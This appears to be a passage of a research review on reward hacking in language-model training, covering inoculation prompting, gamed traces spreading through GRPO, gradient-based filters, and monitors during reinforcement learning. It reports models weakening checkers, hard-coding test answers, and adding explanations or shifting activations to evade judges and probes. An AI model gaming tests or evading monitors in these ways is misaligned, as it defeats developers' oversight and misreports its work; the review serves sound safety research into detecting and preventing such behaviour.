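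*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model trains entirely on reasoning written backwards from an answer. The researchers collected 100,000 user requests with good answers and had a large Qwen model write the reasoning with the answer in view. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on the results and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and AIME 2025.

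| Reasoning used for training | 8B, science | 8B, AIME | 32B, science | 32B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.1% | 70.0% | 64.1% | 73.3% |
| Written with the answer visible | 49.5% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 56.7% |
| The same, with an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end | 51.0% | 35.0% | 60.1% | 52.5% |
| Written from an abstract outline | 53.2% | 40.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
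| The same, by a generator trained to use outlines | 56.6% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 59.2% |

Instructing the model to hide the answer hardly helped. Peng and colleagues measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token, and found that the reduction was larger when they told the model to conceal the answer. They compare this to telling a person not to think of a white bear. The outlines worked better. In an outline, the model first lists the kinds of step it will take, such as planning or checking, without giving any values.

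Peng and colleagues attribute part of the collapse on AIME to training data with nothing like competition mathematics, so the visible answers shouldn't be blamed for all of it. Their AIME results also don't include a model trained on ordinary forward reasoning. They made that comparison on a smaller dataset, using a test of general requests, and forward reasoning scored only slightly higher than reasoning with the answer visible (45.2 against 44.0). Still, the way the reasoning was written mattered, since the 8-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on AIME with the best outlines than with plain visible answers.

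Self-distillation, which rescores a model's own attempt with feedback in the context, can also use a worked solution in place of the feedback. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this version. The copy of the model that does the scoring has the solution in its context, so it gives low probability to expressions of doubt like "wait" and "maybe". The model then learns to skip the exploration it needs when it doesn't have the answer. In one set of experiments described in the review, this lowered the scores of models that reason at length by up to 17%, while models tuned only to follow instructions improved.

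The type of hint matters too. In another study that Robert and Qader discuss, a stronger model taught a weaker one, and the score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, was 63.0 when the teacher was shown nothing extra, 59.5 when it was shown only the final answer, and 71.3 when it was given step-by-step hints. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) points out that gains may not come from the hint, because the scoring copy may also be running in a mode that allows it to think at length while the student is not, and this alone can improve the student. The paper covers research up to November 2026 and leaves open whether a teacher that solves problems with the solution in view can teach a student to solve them without it.

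### Honest solutions that taught gaming

In these examples the extra text was meant to help. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner instead used extra text that encouraged gaming, then removed every output that gamed.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with the test cases in the prompt. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test's input as a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and warned that it would not be rewarded otherwise. With this prompt, 28% of its outputs special-cased a test.

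The researchers then drew ten outputs per problem and kept one honest solution, if there was one. A language model judged which outputs were honest, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand. This left 146 examples. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed and another with the prompt left in, and tested both on new problems of the same kind.

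The two training sets differed only in whether they included the system prompt. The copy trained with the prompt gamed less than before, as one would expect after training on only honest solutions, but the copy trained without it gamed significantly more.

The solutions were honest, but the reasoning before them was often about the tests. Half of the kept outputs mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a test incorrectly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model pointed out the mistake, considered adding a condition to work around it, and decided to write the correct program first. The final program was correct, so the example passed the filter.

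Azarbal and colleagues also trained on gaming solutions only. This produced the most gaming when the system prompt was removed for training. When the prompt was kept, it produced only slightly more gaming than honest solutions had with the prompt removed. That small difference is less alarming than it sounds, because a model trained on gaming together with an instruction to game can learn to follow the instruction without learning to game in its absence.

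The researchers confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think it almost certainly doesn't explain why frontier models game tests today, since a developer would rarely ask for gaming and then delete the request. They worry more broadly that if some other part of training makes a model reason more about gaming, the model might game more even if the developer catches and discards every instance.

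### Three possible explanations

The most mundane possible explanation is that some gamed examples got through the filter. With only 146 examples, even a few would matter. Azarbal searched them for warning signs, such as the word "incorrect", and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed. The multiple-choice version is better evidence against this explanation, because the model picks between a legitimate program and a special-cased one, and no judge is needed to tell them apart. The effect first appeared in that version, so imperfect filtering is unlikely to be the main cause.

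Another candidate is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. In the standard demonstration, a developer tells a model that it loves cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. After checking that the outputs contain only numbers, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the original model on them. The copy then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. If honest programs can carry a trace of the prompt in the same way, no content filter would remove it.

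The effect is real but seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists of numbers for each trait. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, and its *rank* controls how many there are. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network.

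The system prompt mattered just as much. Before training, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time. It was then trained at rank 8 on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model being trained as ChatGPT. After training, it named wolves 97.9% of the time under that same prompt, but 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt.

In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, the copy that gamed more saw the same kind of prompt in training and testing, so this sensitivity to context doesn't rule out a subliminal effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works either. But 146 examples is very few compared with 10,000, and the results on other models are hard to explain this way. Subliminal transfer is supposed to depend on the two models sharing a starting point, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's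 honest solutions:

- GPT-4o gamed more after training without the system prompt.
- GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which gamed a lot to begin with, gamed less.
- Every model gamed more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, which leaves room for a subliminal contribution on top of something else.

The best explanation for the rest is that fine-tuning reinforced the reasoning along with the solution. There is independent evidence that reasoning affects the text that follows it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions where they included a certain item in over 99% of their answers. Inserting hints against that item into the models' reasoning lowered the rate by 73 to 92 percentage points.

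A simple example with invented numbers illustrates how this could work. Suppose the model games 54% of the time when its reasoning contains an intention to pass the tests and 2% of the time otherwise, and that the system prompt produces this intention in half of all attempts. Then 28% of attempts game, and 32% of the honest ones contain the intention, which matches both observed figures. Now suppose fine-tuning changes only how often the intention appears, lowering it from 50% to 32%.

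| Case | Intention before | Gaming before | Intention after | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt kept in training and testing | 50% | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| No system prompt, model that rarely thinks about tests | 5% | 5% | 32% | 19% |
| No system prompt, model that often thinks about tests | 60% | 33% | 32% | 19% |

The same training data lowers gaming in the first and third cases and raises it in the second. Azarbal and colleagues observed changes in the same directions, including the fall for GPT-4.1.

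The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that fine-tuning doesn't change the link between intending to game and gaming. Every training example that contains the intention ends in an honest program, which should teach the model to consider gaming and then decide against it. A model that imitated the data perfectly would never game. The explanation therefore works only if the model's reasoning changes faster than what it does afterwards. If so, training for longer or on more examples might eventually reverse the effect.

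An obvious experiment would be to train on the programs alone, without any reasoning. If gaming still rose, the reasoning couldn't be responsible. Azarbal agreed that this would be very informative, but no published study seems to have done it. Nief and colleagues' number lists come closest, since they contain no reasoning and still transmit a preference under the right conditions. But that preference is for a particular animal, which is very different from a tendency to special-case tests.

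Removing the reasoning would also change the format of the outputs, and a model that answers immediately might game less for that reason alone. A cleaner version would leave the reasoning in the context but exclude its tokens from the loss, then train on the reasoning but not the program. Discarding solutions that mention the tests would be a simpler check. Azarbal predicted that halving the number of such solutions would shrink the effect by about 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for the other models.

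### Requesting the unwanted trait during training

If removing a request for gaming before training makes a model game more, adding one should make it game less. This is the idea behind *inoculation prompting*, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed at the same time, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer leaves the outputs unchanged but adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts. After training, the model runs with an ordinary prompt.

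Tan and colleagues' simplest example uses GSM8K solutions rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 trained on this data normally uses both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations too. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

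Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. If a model gives Spanish a probability of one in a thousand, a Spanish answer adds about 6.9 to the cross-entropy loss (the negative natural logarithm of 0.001). If the instruction has already raised the probability to 99%, the answer adds about 0.01. The instruction doesn't make capital letters less surprising, so the model still has to learn those.

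In one test of this idea, researchers first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model "You are Bob" then worked about as well as explicitly telling it to speak Spanish. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters worked less well, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Wichers and colleagues applied the method to gaming by training Qwen-2-7B on programs that all hard-coded the answer to the visible test, with an instruction in each prompt to write code that passes only that test. Under ordinary prompts, the resulting model wrote more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than before training, although every training example gamed the test. Presumably it had learned Python syntax and how to follow a request from the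 same examples. Instructions unrelated to gaming worked much worse, so it isn't enough for the training and test prompts to differ.

An instruction that brings out the trait more strongly before training tends to suppress it better afterwards. Across instructions, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of Wichers and colleagues' comparisons. This fits the account based on surprise, but Qwen-2-7B fits it less well, because none of the instructions made it hard-code anything before training. Perhaps they made hard-coding more likely, but still too rare to show up in samples.

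Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. For a model that was learning to agree with users' solutions, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". If the trait is harmful, the model may refuse the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to bring out the trait they named, and that asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked better than the original wording.

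Other prompts can also still bring out the trait after inoculation. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts not used in training could elicit the behaviour they had inoculated against. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to comply when explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour.

Both papers tested fine-tuning on fixed datasets. In expert iteration, the developer would sample with the ordinary prompt and add the instruction only for the fine-tuning step. If the method also works in this setting, the next round's samples should contain less gaming, so the benefit could grow with each round. But the developer has to know which trait to name, and an instruction to hard-code test answers may do little to stop the model from learning a trick nobody has noticed.

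## Gaming that passes the filter, and ways to remove it

Inoculation prompting leaves gamed examples in the training data and changes their prompts. The more obvious remedy is to remove those examples, but this requires a better way to detect gaming than the original filter. A filter based only on the proxy reward keeps gamed successes along with real ones, and later training can build on both.

As with right answers from faulty reasoning, gaming makes up more of what passes when the model rarely succeeds honestly. Suppose a share α of the model's attempts are truly correct, and the verifier wrongly accepts a share ε of the rest. By Bayes' rule, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out, the false share of the outputs that pass is

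(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

Language models used as verifiers often accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites one with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on competition mathematics. If a model solved half the problems, about 29% of the outputs that passed this verifier would be wrong. Another verifier in the review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so at the same solve rate about 3% of the outputs that passed would be wrong. The stricter verifier is usually better for expert iteration, because a wrongly rejected solution can be replaced by sampling again.

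### How a few gamed examples spread

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied how gamed examples that pass a filter affect later training. They turned the number game Countdown into a programming task with two files. One file states the problem and leaves a blank for the solution, and the other contains the code that checks the solution. The model returns edited copies of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned check accepts the returned solution, and the true reward is 1 if the solution solves the original problem. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward without solving the original problem, by weakening the check or changing the problem, and the researchers can detect exactly when this happens.

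o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, generated about 16,000 traces (reasoning plus edited files). When it couldn't find a solution, it sometimes gamed the check without being told to. Filtering on the proxy reward left 15,599 traces, of which about 1.2%, or roughly 190, were gamed. The filter therefore removed about 400 of the roughly 590 traces that didn't solve the problem. If a weaker teacher had solved half the problems and gamed the check at the same rate on the rest, about 24% of the kept traces would have been gamed.

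Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO to train eight open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting. Without the o4-mini data, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to game the reward, while the other six got better at the actual task.

The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the filtered traces and ran GRPO. All six still gamed close to 0% of the time when GRPO began. By the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B gamed more than 96% of the time, and both had become worse at solving the problems honestly. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

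The way GRPO assigns credit probably explains how so few examples could have such a large effect. With eight attempts at each of 32 problems, a model that games 1.2% of the time produces about three gamed outputs per update. If these fall on problems the model can't solve, as o4-mini's did, each may be the only success in its group and so get the largest possible advantage. Before the fine-tuning, most of the models gamed too rarely for GRPO to reinforce it.

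It isn't clear why some models gamed less than others. The two that gamed most were among the larger ones, but size may not be the reason, because Khalifa and colleagues trained the seven- and eight-billion-parameter models with LoRA and the smaller ones with full fine-tuning.

Another experiment tested whether the small models had been trained on too few gamed examples. Each training set had 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were gamed. The 20% set needs 400 gamed traces, more than the filtered data contained, so the researchers must have repeated some or generated more. Llama-3.2-3B ended up gaming about 80% of the time with every mixture, but took longest with 5%. With the 5% mixture, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With the 10% and 20% mixtures, both reached between 45% and 52%.

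The proportion of gamed examples seems to matter more than their number. The 5% mixture has only 100 gamed examples, fewer than the full dataset has, yet it led to far more gaming in Llama-3.2-3B. But it also has far fewer honest examples, so the model may have been less able to earn the reward honestly.

Contaminated fine-tuning may not always be harmful. With GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-3B gamed about 60% of the time, much more than after fine-tuning on the 5% mixture. The honest examples that made up the other 95% of that mixture may have reduced gaming by teaching the model to solve the problems.

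### What the models learn from the gamed examples

The fine-tuning data also affected how the models gamed. Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on o4-mini's traces, weakened the check in almost every gamed output. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to game through GRPO alone, left the check intact and changed the target number to one it could reach.

Gaming also spread to other programming tasks, as it did after best-of-n training on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the models problems from HumanEval and a LeetCode collection with up to three tests visible. They counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests had hard-coded answers or used a similar shortcut.

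| Model | HumanEval, original model | HumanEval, after GRPO | LeetCode, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, gamed 3% of the time on HumanEval after fine-tuning and 17% after GRPO. Hard-coding answers is a different trick from rewriting the check, so the models had learned something more general than the trick in the training data.

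These figures rely on GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to detect gaming. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) compared six models at this task in *RH-Detect* and found GPT-5 Nano the weakest, with a false-positive rate of 35%. In Khalifa and colleagues' tests, however, it flagged only 3% or 4% of the original models' passing solutions and agreed with human labels 75% to 97% of the time. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain an increase this large.

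Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to game its reward later, even when the examples aren't obviously gamed. *OPD Before RL* (2026) fine-tuned a model on science answers that a teacher had written to satisfy a grading rubric. During later reinforcement learning, the model increasingly earned high scores by claiming to meet the rubric's requirements without providing the required content. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for a model that had started with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the student on text the student writes.

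When the researchers regraded the flagged responses and told the judge to give no credit for such claims, the fine-tuned model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other model's score barely changed.

### Cleaning the data or changing the reward

Khalifa and colleagues tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models that gamed most. Removing the gamed traces before fine-tuning worked best. It kept gaming near zero throughout GRPO, and the model's true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy.

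The next best method was to penalize gaming during reinforcement learning. A real solution still received a reward of 1, but a gamed one received 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Gaming then earns a higher average reward than an honest attempt only if the model's success rate on the problem is below 1 − p. With p = 0.25, that includes every problem the model solves less than 75% of the time, so it makes sense that larger penalties worked better. All three penalties brought gaming below 20% while the model kept improving at the task. Increasing the penalty also reduced gaming on HumanEval from 38% to 15% and on the LeetCode problems from 14% to 3%.

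Forbidding gaming in the prompt reduced it faster but damaged the model. True reward fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one.

Inoculation prompting had mixed results. When given an instruction that described the loophole, the model gamed nearly every problem during training, but it almost never did so once the researchers removed the instruction. However, gaming so often gave the model little practice at solving problems, and its true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

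Cleaning the data requires checking each example's true reward once, before training starts, while a penalty requires a detector that runs on every new sample. In Countdown-Code, a model can't game the reward without changing something other than the blank it is supposed to fill, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect it. The same comparison could have cleaned the fine-tuning data. Few real tasks are this easy to check, because a program can hard-code an answer without changing the tests.

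A model fine-tuned on clean data can still discover gaming on its own in later training, as two of the eight models did. Filtering out solutions that game the tests also leaves in honest solutions whose reasoning discusses how to game them, and training on such solutions increased gaming in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment.

### Filtering by the effect on the model

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, propose a filter for gaming that isn't visible in the text. Their method, GRIFT, compares the changes that training on each output would make to the model:

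1. Add small LoRA adapters to the five layers where the model's internal representations change most from one layer to the next.
2. For each output, calculate the gradient of the ordinary fine-tuning loss with respect to the adapters.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection and scale it to length one. This is the output's fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters.
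5. Have an expert (in the experiments, a strong language model) read 16 typical outputs from each cluster and decide which cluster is more honest.
6. Score every output by its distance from the two cluster centres.

They tested it on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts leaked the answer in disguise, for example as a problem's ID number. A model could use the leak while writing a plausible derivation. To identify such cases, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and counted an output as honest only if the model still got the right answer. They also used multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can guess.

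They began reinforcement learning on the flawed problems and stopped before gaming became dominant. They then ran one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning from that checkpoint, applying an extra filter to the outputs with correct answers. The rival filter, TRACE, cuts a chain of thought short at several points and tests how early the model can give the accepted answer. The mathematics and programming scores count only answers that don't depend on the leak.

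| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| RFT on random correct outputs | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| RFT with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| RFT with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without the leaks | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

On mathematics problems, 88% of the outputs that GRIFT kept passed the test with a wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE. On programming, RFT with either of the other selection rules made the model worse than the starting checkpoint. GRIFT's lead over TRACE is about 21 of 271 problems in programming, but only nine of 440 in mathematics and seven of 230 in logic.

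Even in the cleaner mathematics set, about 12% of the examples were gamed, ten times the share in the Countdown-Code data. Wang and colleagues stopped after one round of fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether more rounds or more reinforcement learning would bring the gaming back.

The method works only while honest outputs are reasonably common. In mathematics, its F1 score, which combines the share of gamed outputs it finds with the share of flagged outputs that are gamed, fell from 0.77 early in training to 0.16 once more than 90% of outputs were gamed. The clustering algorithm tends to divide the outputs into groups of similar size, which doesn't match the real division when nearly all of them are gamed.

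The language model that labels the clusters also overestimates how many outputs are honest. On the programming problems, it judged 94% to 100% of the outputs it read from the better cluster to be honest, while the test with wrong hints put the figure between 55% and 59%. It still chose the right cluster, which is all the method requires, but a developer who relied on its estimate would think the data was almost free of gaming.

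An ordinary reward model isn't a dependable substitute for these filters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used one for rejection sampling on models that already had undesirable behaviours.

The 2026 paper found that models trained to game rewards misbehaved less after 13 of 20 runs. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Monitors during training

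In reinforcement learning, the developer can either lower the reward of a suspicious output or drop the output, while expert iteration only allows dropping it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two approaches using GRPO on Qwen3-4B. The model could earn the full reward for a LeetCode problem by replacing the function that graded its solution. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in gaming.

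A solution that passes earns 3 points, valid code earns another 0.5, and the standard penalty for a flagged output is 3. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random. A gamed output then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. If the model solves 35% of problems, an honest attempt earns more on average, 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

More generally, with this penalty, honest attempts get a higher average reward than gaming only if the monitor's accuracy is above 1 − s/2, where s is the honest success rate. The model initially solved 20% of the researchers' hard problem set, where the monitor would need 90% accuracy, and 49% of the easy set, where it would need about 76%. Only 60% of unmonitored runs on the easy set ended in gaming. On a problem the model never solves, no accuracy short of 100% is enough.

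Real monitors did worse than this arithmetic suggests. Wong and colleagues tried a language-model judge and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in gaming when the researchers penalised outputs that either monitor flagged. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better despite being no more accurate, because random errors leave no pattern for the model to exploit.

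In runs monitored by the judge, 29% of gamed outputs had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. These explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the gaming. In the runs the researchers examined, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges dropped by 30% to 34% on the same outputs, even though the model had never trained against those judges. A second judge held in reserve would therefore have given only limited protection.

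With the probe, the model first learned forms of gaming that the probe had missed from the start. Its internal representations shifted only later, in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Dropping flagged outputs instead of penalising them prevented this shift, but the probe still let through the gaming it had originally missed. This result is the most relevant to expert iteration, which also drops the outputs its filter catches and trains the model on those it misses. With the judge, dropping flagged outputs was no better than penalising them.

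Stronger penalties suppressed gaming more reliably, but in the harshest setup with a probe, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers that the probe scored favourably. A probe trained on gamed outputs from the same task worked much better, but to train one, the developer first has to let several models learn to game.

Wong and colleagues then combined a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems in two other settings. In medical chat, this reduced agreement with patients' wrong guesses to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. In biography writing, it stopped the model from inventing facts to appear detailed. Their best probe did almost as well as the judge in medical chat but reduced gaming by only nine percentage points in biography writing.

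### Staying close to the original model

A developer can also discourage gaming without detecting it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in an earlier version of the same programming environment. The training prompt described the model as a programmer, and they penalised its KL divergence from the original model under the default prompt. This penalty is large if the model learns to produce, under the default prompt, an exploit that the original model almost never produces, but the model remains freer to change under the training prompt. The ranges below cover four test prompts, including one that forbids gaming.

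| Training | Gaming | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37–43% |
| GRPO | 42–55% | 43–45% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 38–40% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 39–42% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 0–0.2% | 43–45% |

The reduction in gaming is far too large to be noise, but the differences in accuracy are often no larger than the variation between runs. Inoculation did much worse here than in Countdown-Code, perhaps because of the wording of the instruction, which made a large difference in earlier experiments.

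The penalty works only if the original model doesn't game. If the developer measured divergence from a model already fine-tuned on contaminated data, the penalty would help preserve the gaming.

A version for supervised fine-tuning, which would be easy to add to expert iteration, mixes the original model's own answers to the default prompt into the training data. When Zhao and colleagues did this while training Qwen3-4B on gamed examples, gaming under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 9.2%. Gaming under the training prompt rose from 69.0% to 85.1%, so the method mostly confined gaming to that prompt rather than removing it.

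### Removing the opportunity

Sometimes it is easier to fix the tasks. *PushupBench* (2026) describes training a model to count repetitions in exercise videos, some of which displayed a counter on screen. Across 23,000 rollouts, honest counting was right 31% of the time for counts up to five and almost never above 15, while attempts to read the screen rose from 1–2% for counts up to ten to 35% for counts above 40. Nearly all the reward on the long videos therefore came from gaming. The researchers removed the videos with on-screen clues from the training set.

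This reduces the amount of training data somewhat, but it means there is no exploit for a filter to miss. Like several of the other remedies, it requires knowing what the exploit is.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove gamed examples before fine-tuning | A check of true success, once per example | Later training may discover gaming anyway |
| Penalise gaming during reinforcement learning | A detector for every new sample | The model may learn to avoid detection |
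| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour | Uneven results and less learning of the task |
| Filter by gradient fingerprints | The model's weights and a few outputs to inspect | Fails once most outputs are gamed |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | An original model that doesn't game | Little testing outside one environment |
| Remove the exploit from the tasks | Knowledge of the exploit | Loss of training data |

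Cleaning the data before training seems the best choice when the developer can check true success, even if the check takes extra resources, because it doesn't have to be repeated with every update. In expert iteration, however, each round produces new data that must also be checked.

### Selecting for what the filter misses

High accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence of how a filter will perform over several rounds. In Quan and colleagues' comparison, the best detector gave a random gamed output a higher suspicion score than a random honest one about 96% of the time. But on long runs with software tools, the four strongest detectors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on other material. None of the outputs came from a model trained against these detectors.

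An example shows how repeated filtering can make a detector worse. Suppose a model uses an obvious trick in 1% of its attempts and a subtle one in 0.1%. Both tricks always earn the proxy reward, but the detector catches the obvious one 95% of the time and the subtle one only 10% of the time. Honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and the detector wrongly rejects 5% of those successes. Each round uses new problems, and the model imitates the kept data perfectly, learning only how often to use each approach.

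| Round | Obvious trick | Subtle trick | Share of gaming the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 0.1% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 9.7% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 33.7% | 10% |

Total gaming falls from 1.1% to 0.7% after the first round, and the developer might conclude that the filter is working. Gaming then rises quickly, even though the detector catches each trick at the same rate as before. If honest attempts always succeeded, the subtle trick would slowly become rarer, because the detector rejects it more often than honest work. The danger is therefore greatest on hard problems, where honest attempts often fail.

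The developer can look for gaming by checking the true reward on a random sample of the kept outputs, without using the result to select training data. The sample has to be fairly large. At the 1.2% contamination rate in Countdown-Code, a sample of 100 outputs would include no gaming about 30% of the time, and the developer would need about 250 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.
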